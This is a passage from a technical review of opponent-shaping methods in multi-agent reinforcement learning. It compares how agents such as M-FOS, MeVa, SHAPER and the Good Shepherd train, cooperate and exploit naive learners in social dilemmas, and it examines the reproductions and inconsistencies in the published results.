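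The outcome of joint training therefore depends on where the agents start, as is usual with independent learning. An untrained M-FOS network has no particular tendency to reward a partner for cooperating, so in the prisoner's dilemma its partner earns more by defecting. Once both agents defect in nearly every round, neither gets any evidence that reciprocity would have changed the other's behavior. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of both the meta-game and the underlying game. Lu and colleagues called independent learning in such games "highly initialisation dependent and unstable".

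### The training schedule

Their remedy was to control the starting point through the choice of early partners. A parameter λ sets the probability that an M-FOS agent plays naive learners instead of the other M-FOS agent:

1. At the start, λ is 1. The two M-FOS agents never meet, and each learns to influence its own naive learners.
2. After every training update, λ falls by a fixed amount. The agents play each other in a growing share of updates and return to naive learners in the rest.
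3. Once λ reaches 0, the agents play only each other until training ends.

Lu and colleagues wrote that they lowered λ slowly enough for the agents to stay close to optimal against the current mix of partners, but did not report the rates in their paper. Lee and colleagues found the rates in the original code and used them in their 2026 re-runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
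| Fall in λ per update | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| Update at which λ reaches 0 | 667 | 200 |
| Total updates | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Meta-episodes per update | 4,096 | 1, played as 512 parallel games |
| Share of updates in self-play | 66–68% | 89–91% |
| Last update against naive learners | 619–650 | 169–195 |

The amount of training differs far more between the two games than the rates suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent met roughly 1.4 million naive learners and then played about 2.8 million meta-episodes against its partner. In the Coin Game, it met only about 100 naive learners and played its partner about 900 times. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 updates when they trained M-FOS purely to exploit naive learners in the Coin Game. A tenth of that may be too little for an agent to become nearly optimal against naive learners before its training stops including them.

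The gradual handover was inspired by the tracing procedure, which the economist John Harsanyi devised for choosing among a game's equilibria. All players begin with a shared prior, an initial guess at how everyone will act, and work out their best replies to it. They then gradually shift weight from the prior to the players' current strategies, adjusting their replies as they go. When the prior's weight reaches zero, the strategies form an equilibrium of the original game. *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2022) describes a version in which each player maximises its payoff against a weighted average of a prior belief and the others' given strategies. In M-FOS training, the naive learner takes the place of the prior, and λ is its weight. Lu and colleagues did not use the exact procedure because it is impractical with neural networks.

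Tracing does not favor good equilibria by itself. *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* (Liu, 2011) showed that for every Nash equilibrium, at least one prior leads the procedure to it. If the early partners always defected, M-FOS would learn to defect against them, and as λ fell, two defectors would meet with no reason to change. The schedule's success must therefore depend heavily on using naive learners as the early partners, because they reward a reciprocating partner by becoming more cooperative.

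Lu and colleagues also took inspiration from cognitive hierarchy theory, a model from behavioral economics of how far ahead people reason. People at the lowest level do not reason about others at all, and people at each higher level respond to a mix of the levels below. An M-FOS agent trained only on naive learners fits this model well. Later in the schedule it fits less well, because the agent must respond to a partner as sophisticated as itself, whereas people in the theory always assume that others reason less far than they do.

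### Is the schedule necessary?

Lu and colleagues argued that independent learning needed help, and they showed that M-FOS pairs trained with the schedule cooperated. They did not report any pair trained without it, so the paper does not isolate the schedule's effect.

Later evidence supports them. Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers trained only with each other kept defecting, but shapers that had first learned to extort naive learners went on to cooperate, because each extorter made cooperation the other's best reply. The self-play stage also matters. M-FOS agents trained only on naive learners earned almost the lowest self-play score in the 2026 prisoner's dilemma tournament.

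Lee and colleagues report an apparent counterexample. They trained a variant of their method, DUOS, entirely in self-play. DUOS is a meta-learned rule for updating a policy after each inner episode. From random starting policies, two copies reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma within about ten inner episodes, although training included no naive learners. But both copies ran the same rule, and training credited each with the average of their two payoffs. Any change that made one copy more exploitative did the same to the other, so the rule could not improve its score by exploiting its partner. The two M-FOS agents, by contrast, have separate networks and separate rewards, and either can gain at the other's expense.

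### Near-complete cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, which means they cooperated in about 99% of rounds, while two LOLA agents cooperated in about 91%. Lu and colleagues plotted 32 of the policies the M-FOS agents used in the last inner episode, and most were close to tit-for-tat. They believed M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to reach tit-for-tat against itself without higher-order derivatives, access to the other agent's rewards or hand-coded reciprocity.

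Tit-for-tat makes cooperation stable even within one inner episode, because an agent playing it punishes a defection in the next round instead of waiting for the next inner episode. If one agent switched to constant defection while its partner played tit-for-tat, it would get 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one. With the discount factor of 0.96, that averages −1.92, compared with −1 for continued cooperation.

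Cooijmans and colleagues reproduced this result in 2023 by running the original code. They also got −1.01, and the standard error across 30 trained models rounded to zero. A single model stuck in mutual defection would have raised that error to about 0.03, so all 30 must have ended in cooperation or very close to it.

In Lee and colleagues' 2026 experiments, two M-FOS agents trained together scored 2.988 on a payoff scale where mutual cooperation is worth 3. M-FOS samples each inner policy from a probability distribution, and the remaining defection disappeared when the researchers turned sampling off. The agents were already close to full cooperation in the first inner episode because they had settled on it during training, not during the scored match. Lee and colleagues scored each agent with its training partner, so the result does not show how it would perform with an M-FOS agent from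 a different training run.

There is also no result for pairs trained with the genetic algorithm, because Lu and colleagues reported matrix-game self-play only for PPO. This gap matters because PPO had also settled into cooperation with LOLA, but the genetic algorithm found a strategy that exploited LOLA heavily. Two M-FOS agents that look stable under PPO's small steps might be exploitable in a similar way.

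### An even average in Chicken

In Chicken, M-FOS averaged −0.01 against itself, so the agents learned to avoid the crashes that gave LOLA such a low score against itself. The M-FOS score looks like that of two drivers who both swerve every time, which gives each of them 0.

The re-run by Cooijmans and colleagues casts doubt on that reading. Their average was again −0.01, but the standard error across 30 models was 0.13, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 between individual models' scores. Crashes cannot explain this spread, because they only lower scores and would have pulled the average far below −0.01. Some agents must have scored well above zero, which in Chicken requires going straight while the other driver swerves. If one agent always went straight and the other always swerved in every unequal pair, about half of the 30 pairs were unequal.

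Each model's score averages 4,096 matches from different random openings, so luck in a single match doesn't explain the unequal pairs. In those pairs, one agent had learned to go straight and its partner had learned to give way. Either agent could become the winner, so the average across models is near zero. The pair loses nothing overall, because the winner's gain equals the loser's loss. But this arrangement is closer to submission than to the reciprocity that M-FOS pairs learned in the prisoner's dilemma.

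### Unreliable cooperation in the Coin Game

When two M-FOS agents played each other in the original Coin Game experiment, each scored 20.56 over a meta-episode. That was nearly five times what a PPO learner scored against another PPO learner, but less than half what M-FOS scored by exploiting a PPO learner. The agents collected clearly more of their own coins than of each other's, though the score does not show how many of each other's coins they took.

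Lee and colleagues set a pass mark of 15.4, three quarters of the published score, and required at least two of three training runs to reach it. With the original code, the three runs scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, so only one passed. The average of 15.2 was just short of the mark, and even the weakest pair did about twice as well as two PPO learners.

Lee and colleagues' own version of the game gave more extreme results, though they set no pass mark for it. Two pairs scored 29.95 and 25.98, well above the published figure, while the third scored −3.48, slightly worse than indiscriminate greed. All three runs used the same schedule and differed only in random seed, so the results still depended on starting conditions, which the schedule was meant to overcome.

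Three runs per implementation are too few to estimate how often such training fails. The original average over ten runs could also come from a mixture of strong and weak pairs. Several features of the Coin Game could cause these failures. The agents see very few naive learners before the schedule removes them, they have to infer their partner's policy from the record of play, and cooperation takes a sequence of moves instead of a single choice. Lowering λ more slowly would test the first explanation, but Lee and colleagues kept the original rate because they were checking a baseline.

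In 2022, the Cooperative AI Foundation article asked whether two M-FOS agents might converge on bad equilibria, and the run that ended at −3.48 suggests they can. The article also proposed that M-FOS, if stable in self-play, could become a standard in areas such as autonomous driving, and it concluded that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social". That conclusion was based on pairs that had trained together from the start. Agents from different developers would not have done so, and even joint training did not produce cooperation in every Coin Game run.

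### Meta-Value Learning

MeVa, the gradual shaper that Cooijmans and colleagues introduced, offers a second way around the regress. The gradient it follows comes from a function that already accounts for how both players will go on learning. Write x for the current pair of policies, f₁(x) for player 1's return from one inner episode and β for a discount on later inner episodes. When both players use MeVa, player 1's meta-value is

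V₁(x) = f₁(x) + β V₁(x′), where x′ = x + α(∇₁V₁(x), ∇₂V₂(x))

Here x′ is the pair of policies after both players have taken their next learning step of size α. Player 1 moves its own policy in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, and player 2 does the same with V₂. The same value functions produce the steps and predict their consequences, so neither player treats the other as a naive learner. Because V₁ is defined in terms of itself, MeVa can't calculate it directly and trains a neural network to approximate it. MeVa uses the network's current gradients to generate a series of policy updates. For each pair of policies in the series, it then adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the payoff the pair earned plus the discounted prediction for the next pair. Training takes about five minutes on a single GPU for the prisoner's dilemma and the other matrix games.

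Looking further ahead can make the starting point matter less. Cooijmans and colleagues showed this in the Logistic Game, where each player's policy is a single number. The game has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the same one, but neither can get there from the other unless both move. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is nearer, and LOLA reaches the better one from only slightly more starting points. With β above 0.9, MeVa reached it from every starting point they tried. However, this is a coordination game, and neither player is tempted to exploit the other at the better outcome.

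The scores below come from their matrix-game experiments and include their M-FOS re-runs.

| Game | Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | MeVa | −0.55 | −1.15 | −1.05 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS | −0.56 | −1.02 | −1.01 |
| Matching pennies | MeVa | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Matching pennies | M-FOS | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Chicken | MeVa | 0.96 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
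| Chicken | M-FOS | 0.97 | −1.16 | −0.01 |

Two MeVa agents cooperated in about 95% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, slightly less often than two M-FOS agents and about as often as two LOLA agents in the same study. MeVa's consistent predictions therefore produced no more cooperation than LOLA's mistaken ones. In Chicken, two MeVa agents lost much less than two LOLA agents did.

MeVa also exploited M-MAML, the baseline that learns only a good starting policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, MeVa scored −0.53 and M-MAML scored −1.99. In matching pennies, MeVa beat M-MAML by only 0.01 per round.

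The comparison between MeVa and M-FOS is fair only in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, MeVa's co-players took learning steps ten times as large as those of M-FOS's co-players, and in Chicken their steps were a twenty-fifth as large. MeVa's smaller loss to LOLA in Chicken may therefore be due more to a slower LOLA agent than to a better shaper.

MeVa and M-FOS never played each other. Cooijmans and colleagues wrote that such a match would require training the two together and that they saw no clear way to do so fairly. The methods learn so differently that an equal amount of training is hard to define, and a shaper that trains faster could settle on a demanding strategy before its partner has learned to resist it.

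The two agents in MeVa's self-play result are also more closely linked than those in M-FOS's. When both players use MeVa, they share one network that predicts the values for both, so each agent models its partner's learning as accurately as its own. Two MeVa agents with separately trained networks might make conflicting predictions about how they will learn, and the self-play result of −1.05 doesn't measure how they would perform.

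Cooperation between MeVa agents also depended on varying β during training. Cooijmans and colleagues drew a new value for each player at random, favoring values close to 0 and 1, and used 0.95 for the final matches. They varied β to force the network to tell apart policies that look equivalent at any one discount rate. When they instead fixed β at 0.95 throughout training, the agents ended in mutual defection.

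This result may also have arisen because fixing β at 0.95 removed pairings of far-sighted agents with nearly naive ones, similar to those M-FOS trains on while λ is between 0 and 1. In the version of MeVa used for the matrix games, an agent with β = 0 follows only the gradient of its immediate payoff, which makes it a naive learner. The distribution Cooijmans and colleagues used puts about a fifth of all draws of β below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9, so the network often trained on such pairings. They did not test this explanation, and fixing β also removed the variety they considered useful in its own right.

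MeVa has not replaced M-FOS in larger games because its network takes both players' policies as input, which is impractical when those policies are themselves neural networks, as in the Coin Game. Cooijmans and colleagues called this the method's main weakness and suggested summarising a policy by its behaviour instead of its parameters.

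## SHAPER, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd: trained on naive learners, then paired

The M-FOS and MeVa pairs that cooperated had learned to do so together. In 2023, Khan and colleagues instead trained three kinds of shaper against naive learners only, froze them, and paired them in a gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs earned more than any shaper had earned against a naive learner, while others earned almost nothing.

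### Three designs for memory

Khan and colleagues distinguish two things a shaper can remember. "History" is what has happened so far in the current inner episode, and an agent needs it to respond to a defection from the previous round. "Context" is what happened in earlier inner episodes, which shows how the co-player's policy is changing and whether the co-player is still learning.

M-FOS uses the two-network design from Lu and colleagues' Coin Game experiments. The network that chooses moves loses its memory when an inner episode ends, and the vector that steers it stays fixed throughout the next one, so M-FOS can act on new context only once per episode. SHAPER's single network keeps its memory until the meta-episode ends, so every move can depend on anything that happened earlier. To make the comparison fairer, Khan and colleagues gave M-FOS a memory of all previous inner episodes, whereas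 the original used only the latest one.

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) introduces a shaper of the same name that has no memory of its own. It is designed to model an institution whose rules stay fixed while people adapt to them. In the inner loop of training, a naive learner takes 50 gradient steps against a fixed policy. The outer loop then adjusts that policy to raise its total payoff over the 50 steps, and a new random learner replaces the old one. After training, the Good Shepherd plays the same policy from the first inner episode to the last. It can still reciprocate in a repeated matrix game because the game's state includes the previous round.

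Balaguer and colleagues tested the Good Shepherd in 12 two-player games against naive learners and compared it with simple strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. It equalled the best of these in 11 games and clearly beat them all in the prisoner's dilemma. They also trained a version to share out a common pool among four people, who each decided how much to pay in, so as to maximise their total welfare. The groups did better with this agent than with standard rules such as equal shares.

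### Evolution strategies

Long meta-episodes make it hard for PPO to identify which of a shaper's many choices raised the total reward. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a meta-episode has 100 inner episodes of 100 rounds (10,000 moves) in the prisoner's dilemma and 500 inner episodes of 128 steps (64,000 moves) in the gridworld.

Khan and colleagues therefore trained the shapers with evolution strategies, which need only the total for each meta-episode. In each generation, the method makes N copies of the shaper's parameters θ and adds random noise σεₙ to each. Every copy plays whole meta-episodes and earns a total Jₙ. The method then estimates the direction that would raise the total:

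∇J(θ) ≈ (1 / Nσ) Σₙ Jₙ εₙ

Noise that came with a high total gets a large weight, so θ moves towards the copies that did well. Unlike Lu and colleagues' genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy uses the results of every copy, good or bad. Khan and colleagues used 1,000 copies per generation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the gridworld. The copies can play at the same time on separate processors, which is one reason Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) chose the same method for the long meta-episodes in *Leading the Pack*. Even so, training one shaper in the gridworld took about five days.

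### Exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma

Unlike Lu and colleagues, Khan and colleagues had their agents play out every round. The naive learner's policy was a table of probabilities, which PPO updated after each inner episode. The payoffs were 0, −1, −2 and −3. The paper's payoff table swaps the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, which would make cooperating the better move whatever the co-player did. The published code, UCL DARK's *Pax*, uses the usual order, and the finding that two naive learners earned −2 each confirms it.

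The cooperation rates below are calculated from scores that Khan and colleagues rounded to one decimal place, so the rates could be off by about five percentage points.

| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score | Agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
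| Naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0% | 0% |

SHAPER scored close to the maximum of 0, defecting in about nine out of ten rounds while the learner cooperated in nearly all of them. Khan and colleagues call the behavior of all three shapers extortion-like, but only the Good Shepherd's scores fit a fixed extortionate policy. Such a policy can reach only about −0.5. SHAPER scored higher, so it must have kept the learner cooperating long after cooperation had stopped benefiting the learner.

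The learner's settings probably made this easier. It took eight optimiser steps after each inner episode with a learning rate of 1, large enough to raise its chance of cooperating from one half to above 99% in a single update. A learner that almost never defects gathers almost no evidence that defecting would score higher, so SHAPER could defect with little risk. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also reported converged scores, which give less weight to the early episodes in which the shaper is still teaching the learner to cooperate. For both reasons, SHAPER's −0.1 is not directly comparable with the −0.51 that M-FOS scored in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

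The Good Shepherd's −1.0 looks low compared with its original results. Balaguer and colleagues found that it did clearly better than tit-for-tat, which would also earn −1.0 against a learner that always cooperated. Against the same learner, a fixed policy that reciprocated five of every seven cooperative moves could earn about −0.7. The gap between SHAPER and the Good Shepherd may therefore partly reflect how well each one trained, as well as the value of memory.

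Matching pennies separates the two effects more cleanly, because no fixed policy can keep winning it. Against the naive learner, SHAPER averaged 0.9 per round and M-FOS 0.8, or wins in about 95% and 90% of rounds. The Good Shepherd averaged 0. M-FOS won only about 60% of rounds in Lu and colleagues' version, where it had to fix a memory-one policy before each inner episode. With 100 rounds and a memory of them, a shaper can learn during the episode which side the learner currently favors and then play against it.

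### A gridworld where both players gain

"IPD in the Matrix", since renamed STORM, turns the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) into a game played by moving around an 8×8 grid. The players see only part of the grid and collect two kinds of coin, Cooperate and Defect. A player holding one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with 25% probability. Once both players hold at least one coin, either can fire a short beam at the other. If it hits, both receive a prisoner's dilemma payoff that depends on the coins they hold. They then see each other's coins for five steps before the grid resets and they start collecting again.

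The table shows points per inner episode, and its naive learners are recurrent networks trained with PPO. The number of meetings in an inner episode isn't fixed, so a player can raise its score by meeting its partner more often as well as by earning more per meeting. All the scores against naive learners were positive, which the matrix game's payoffs of 0 to −3 could not have produced.

| Agent | Agent's score | Naive learner's score | Combined |
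|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 | 43.93 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 | 40.51 |
| M-FOS (evolution strategies) | 15.49 | 23.88 | 39.37 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | 7.42 | 7.28 | 14.70 |
| Pre-trained naive learner, now frozen | 6.33 | 6.96 | 13.29 |
| Naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 | 11.12 |

Here the learners gained from being shaped, and one paired with SHAPER earned almost four times as much as one paired with another naive learner. The frozen learner in the fifth row is a control that was already good at the game but had not learned to shape. Its partners earned only 6.96, so a competent partner alone does not explain the gains.

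SHAPER in effect kept the learner from defecting until it had some experience of cooperating. In the first 20 or so inner episodes, SHAPER picked up almost every coin on the grid, especially the Defect coins. That left mostly Cooperate coins for the learner, which earned something when it used them and so learned to collect more. Later, about 60% of the learner's coins and 40% of SHAPER's were Cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners.

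This explains how the learner came to cooperate, but not why SHAPER exploited it so much less than in the matrix game. One likely reason is that a matrix-game learner has to play all 100 rounds, however badly it does. In the gridworld, players meet only if both have first collected a coin, and a learner that gained nothing from meetings would have no reason to collect a coin for the next one. The gridworld learner also used a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 1, so it was less likely to become fixed on cooperation after a few good episodes. Khan and colleagues did not vary either feature separately.

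The SHAPER paper describes its result as a "collectively better equilibrium for both players" than any other shaping method reached. The players' combined score was the highest, but the learner itself did better with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd. Both of those shapers earned much less than the learners they were shaping, so "extortion" does not describe their play here. Willi (2026), one of SHAPER's developers, writes in the thesis *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* that opponent shaping often leads to "pro-social behaviour where naive methods fail". That was true of the gridworld in these experiments, but in the matrix game SHAPER left the learner worse off than mutual defection would have.

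The scores of the two weaker shapers are in some doubt because an appendix reports very different medians, also over 100 runs. M-FOS has a mean of 15.49 but a median of 10.47, and the Good Shepherd's learner has a mean of 24.35 but a median of 6.84. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and the reported standard deviations are 1.28 and 0.83, so the two tables cannot both be right about the same runs. Another set of runs, each lasting 1,000 inner episodes, supports the means, with 14.69 for M-FOS and 25.43 for the Good Shepherd's learner. SHAPER's figures barely differ between the tables.

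### Pairing the shapers

Each cross-play match took place in the gridworld and lasted one meta-episode. SHAPER and M-FOS could adapt during a match, but the Good Shepherd could not. The scores are averages over five runs. When an agent was paired with another of the same type, their combined score is calculated on the assumption that both earned the same.

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Combined |
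|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER and Good Shepherd | 28.61 | 20.23 | 48.84 |
| SHAPER and SHAPER | 16.48 | 16.48 | 32.96 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 16.25 | 16.25 | 32.50 |
| SHAPER and M-FOS | 7.32 | 5.08 | 12.40 |
| Good Shepherd and M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 | 3.26 |
| Good Shepherd and Good Shepherd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Khan and colleagues concluded that SHAPER's policies were more robust with unfamiliar partners and led to better outcomes for the pair. Much of the table supports this conclusion. When each was paired with the other two kinds of shaper, SHAPER averaged about 18 points, the Good Shepherd about 11 and M-FOS about 3. The Good Shepherd also earned far more with SHAPER than with any other partner in the table. But SHAPER and M-FOS together earned only slightly more than two naive learners, and M-FOS earned three times as much with another M-FOS agent as it did with SHAPER.

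They pointed out that SHAPER and M-FOS did about equally well with a partner trained by the same method, each earning about 16 points, but did not explain why either lost so much when paired with the other. Both had learned to make naive learners cooperate. If each had simply been too demanding to cooperate with another shaper, the matches between two SHAPERs and between two M-FOS agents should have gone badly too.

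A mismatch of habits seems more likely. Players in the gridworld have to find each other, hold coins at the same time and aim a beam, and different training runs may produce different ways of doing this. Two agents with the same habits could work together smoothly even if neither could adjust to an agent with different ones. It would help to know whether each agent was paired with an exact copy or with one from a different training run, but Khan and colleagues do not say. If they used exact copies, the scores of about 16 would be weak evidence of how two independently trained SHAPERs would perform together.

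The paper also doesn't explain why two Good Shepherds score zero together. Two naive learners score 5.56 each while mostly defecting, so even mutual defection must add to the score. Two Good Shepherds that met at all would therefore have scored above zero. Because they scored exactly 0 in every run, they almost certainly never completed a meeting.

The Good Shepherd may have learned to rely on its partner to start each meeting. A naive learner would learn to do this during the meta-episode because it earns reward. SHAPER evidently could do it too, since SHAPER and the Good Shepherd were the most successful pair in the table. Two Good Shepherds would each wait for the other, and neither has a memory it could use to recognize that waiting was pointless. However, this does not explain why the Good Shepherd and M-FOS did so badly together, because two M-FOS agents met often enough to earn 16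 points each.

The table is therefore limited evidence about cooperation. A low score could come from defection or from a lack of meetings, and Khan and colleagues report neither the number of meetings nor the coins the players held in cross-play. They did not run cross-play in the matrix game, where every round is a meeting and the scores would have shown who cooperated. Lee and colleagues paired SHAPER with M-FOS in the plain prisoner's dilemma in 2026, and both scored only slightly more than they would have by both defecting.

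### How much the results depend on the setup

The optimiser mattered about as much as the shaper's design. In the gridworld, M-FOS earned 15.49 against naive learners when trained with evolution strategies but only 7.42 with PPO, little more than the frozen naive learner earned. Replacing M-FOS with SHAPER then added another seven points. Khan and colleagues suggested that M-FOS could in principle represent the same strategies as SHAPER, but that its two-part design made good ones harder to find with evolution strategies. Greater capacity does not explain SHAPER's advantage, since it had about 22,000 parameters to M-FOS's 29,000.

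The researchers tested the value of context with a learner that stopped learning after two inner episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. After that, shaping has no effect, and the best response is to exploit the learner's fixed policy. SHAPER used its memory to detect the change. It defected against both learners that had stopped at cooperation and those that had stopped at defection, and averaged −0.8. When the researchers wiped its memory after every inner episode, it averaged −1.25. The Good Shepherd kept playing its usual policy of rewarding the learner, although rewards could no longer change the learner's behaviour.

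Context matters less when one inner episode contains enough information. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, SHAPER won 0.5 per round with its memory intact and 0 when the researchers wiped its memory between episodes. With 100 rounds per episode, it won 0.5 either way, because it could work out the learner's policy within each episode.

The learner plays many games in parallel and updates from all of them, but each copy of the shaper's memory covers only one game. The original M-FOS code averaged these memories to give the shaper information from all the games, which Lu and colleagues had not discussed. Khan and colleagues found that averaging helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference elsewhere.

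A more serious problem appeared in the Coin Game, where the Good Shepherd scored highest despite having no memory. It got 5.44 to the learner's −4.17, ahead of SHAPER's 4.63 to −3.35. An agent without memory should not be able to punish defections, but on such a small grid the current position often reveals the last move. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just taken a coin of the other's colour. Khan and colleagues concluded that the Coin Game is a poor test of whether an agent can shape over long sequences of moves.

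A shaper can also win the Coin Game without teaching its co-player anything, because by the end of training it has played many thousands of times, while each new learner starts from nothing. Khan and colleagues found that the shaper could take all the coins before the learner reached any, which left the learner with nothing to learn from. They recommended checking that a new learner can still improve against an experienced opponent. In their version of the game, new learners passed this check once the researchers centred each player's view of the grid on that player.

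This may be relevant to earlier Coin Game results too. A player that takes every coin regardless of colour gains one point per coin, and the other player loses two points for each coin of its own colour, which is half of them, so the two scores are equal and opposite. The scores from Lee and colleagues' re-run of the original M-FOS code are close to this. Other ways of playing could produce the same totals, and only a count of which coins each player took would show whether this is what happened.

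SHAPER seems to have done some shaping in the Coin Game. At the start of an inner episode, it chose a coin of its own colour 25% of the time if the learner had just done so, but only 15% of the time if neither player had collected a coin yet. Later it mostly took the learner's coins, but still left them about a quarter of the time after the learner had cooperated. Khan and colleagues thought the learner would have stopped cooperating without this occasional reward. M-FOS was less exploitative, scoring 3.13 to its learner's 2.27, so both players gained.

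### The 2026 re-run

In 2026, Lee and colleagues retrained SHAPER for their tournament and flagged its result in the prisoner's dilemma. It averaged 2.97 points per round over three training runs, below the 3.15 threshold they had set, and only one run passed.

Meta-episodes in the tournament have 50 inner episodes of 20 rounds, a tenth as many moves as in Khan and colleagues' format. A SHAPER agent trained in the longer format earned 3.63 there but only 2.67 in the shorter one. Lee and colleagues set the bar at the midpoint, 3.15, rather than at a score from the original paper, to test whether training in the shorter format would recover at least half of the loss. SHAPER recovered about 31%. The original result could still be right, since the failed check shows only that SHAPER adapted poorly to short meta-episodes, which give it less time to profit from a learner it has shaped.

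The 3.63 is a better guide to whether the original result holds up. As a normalised payoff it is about 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the −0.1 that Khan and colleagues reported. Both are well above the 1 for mutual cooperation, so SHAPER still exploited its co-player, but much less than in the original result. The gap could come from the different payoffs or from averaging over different parts of the meta-episode.

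The training budget is also uncertain. Khan and colleagues' paper lists 5,000 generations, a learning rate of 0.01 and a network of 25 units for the prisoner's dilemma, but their configuration files specify 1,000 generations, a rate of 0.1 and 16 units. Lee and colleagues followed the files because a 16-unit network matches the parameter count printed in the paper. In matching pennies, the retrained SHAPER scored 0.72 and 0.76 in the two roles, well above the passing thresholds of 0.34 and 0.52.

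## Several shapers in games with three to five players

A shaper's rewards and punishments fall on one co-player in a two-player game, but in a larger group they fall on everyone, including players who did nothing to earn them. Souly and colleagues studied this in *Leading the Pack*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security, by putting one or more SHAPER agents into groups of three, four and five players. A single shaper did well with three players but less reliably with more. Adding shapers raised the group's total payoff in one game, lowered it past a certain point in another, and mostly didn't help in games where a majority had to cooperate.

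### Four games for larger groups

The table gives the payoffs for a group of n players, of whom k cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, j is how many of a player's co-players cooperate, and payoffs start at 0 for a lone cooperator.

| Game | Cooperators needed with 3, 4 and 5 players | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No minimum | 2j | 2j + 1 |
| Snowdrift | 1, 1, 1 | Benefit minus a share of the cost | Benefit |
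| Tragedy of the Commons | 2, 3, 3 | 2 (−3 if too few) | 5 (0 if too few) |
| Stag Hunt | 2, 2, 3 | 6k/n − 3 (−3 if too few) | 6k/n (0 if too few) |

The prisoner's dilemma keeps the incentives of the two-player game. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives each of the others two, so with n players, every extra cooperator adds 2n − 3 points to the group's total. That is one point with two players and seven with five, while the amount a player gains by defecting stays at one point.

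In Snowdrift, the players are stuck behind a snowed-in road. Those who shovel split a fixed cost, and everyone benefits once the road is clear. In the Tragedy of the Commons, a contributor pays 3, and each player receives 5 if enough of them contribute.

This Stag Hunt is harder than the two-player version, in which hunting the stag was the best reply to a partner who did the same. Here everyone shares the meat, but only the hunters lose points for hunting. If two of three players hunt, the third gets 4 by staying at home and 3 by joining them. Souly and colleagues say more than half the players must hunt, but their formula requires only half, which makes a difference only with four players. Under the formula, two hunters out of four each earn 0, no more than if nobody had hunted.

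### Who trained with whom

Each inner episode had 100 rounds, and each meta-episode had 1,000 inner episodes, ten times as many as in Khan and colleagues' two-player prisoner's dilemma. Souly and colleagues compared SHAPER with the naive learners, which were recurrent networks trained with PPO, and with a version of LOLA that estimates its gradients from sampled play.

They trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, using 100 candidates per generation compared with Khan and colleagues' 1,000. In games with several shapers, each candidate was a group of shapers. Each group played against copies of the same naive learners, and the most successful groups supplied the parameters for the next generation. Shapers played only with members of their own group, so those in the same game had trained together from the start, unlike the shapers in Khan and colleagues' cross-play.

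The paper is less clear about what each shaper was trained to maximise. The pseudocode keeps one running reward per meta-episode and updates every shaper from it, which suggests a shared reward, but elsewhere the paper describes shapers as maximising only their own.

### One shaper among naive learners

With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in all four games. With four or five players, its success varied, and it struggled most in the Tragedy of the Commons and Stag Hunt. In most games, it raised total welfare more than LOLA did. In some games where it could not exploit the learners, it accepted a lower payoff and cooperated, which spared the group a worse outcome.

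Souly and colleagues chart the payoffs, rescaled for each game and averaged over five runs, but give no numerical rate for the decline. They are also inconsistent about its extent. They write in their introduction that shaping consistently produced higher welfare than the baselines, but they also report that both SHAPER and LOLA stopped finding better outcomes than naive learners as the groups grew. In the abstract they credit the gains to "model-based" methods, their term for the LOLA family, although the model-free SHAPER did better in most games.

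The contribution threshold matters as well as group size. The Tragedy of the Commons needs three contributors whether there are four or five players, so the larger group can have one more free rider and still succeed. If everyone chose at random, enough players would contribute in 50% of rounds with five players but only 31% with four. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may perform poorly "in the limit" of many players, but they are extrapolating from three group sizes, and difficulty doesn't rise steadily across them.

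### Why a lone shaper loses influence

The prisoner's dilemma shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the shaper plays proportional tit-for-tat, cooperating with a probability equal to the share of its co-players who cooperated in the previous round. In a game with n players, one learner's cooperation raises that probability by 1/(n − 1), and the shaper's cooperation gives the learner 2 points. A learner who cooperates therefore gives up 1 point and gets back, on average, 2 points with two players, 1 with three, 0.67 with four and 0.5 with five. With four or five players, the learner does better by defecting, even though the shaper reciprocates.

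A harsher rule can restore the incentive to cooperate. If the shaper cooperates only when every learner cooperated in the previous round, each learner would lose 2 points by defecting. But this works only once all the other learners are cooperating, and newly initialised learners are very unlikely to start that way.

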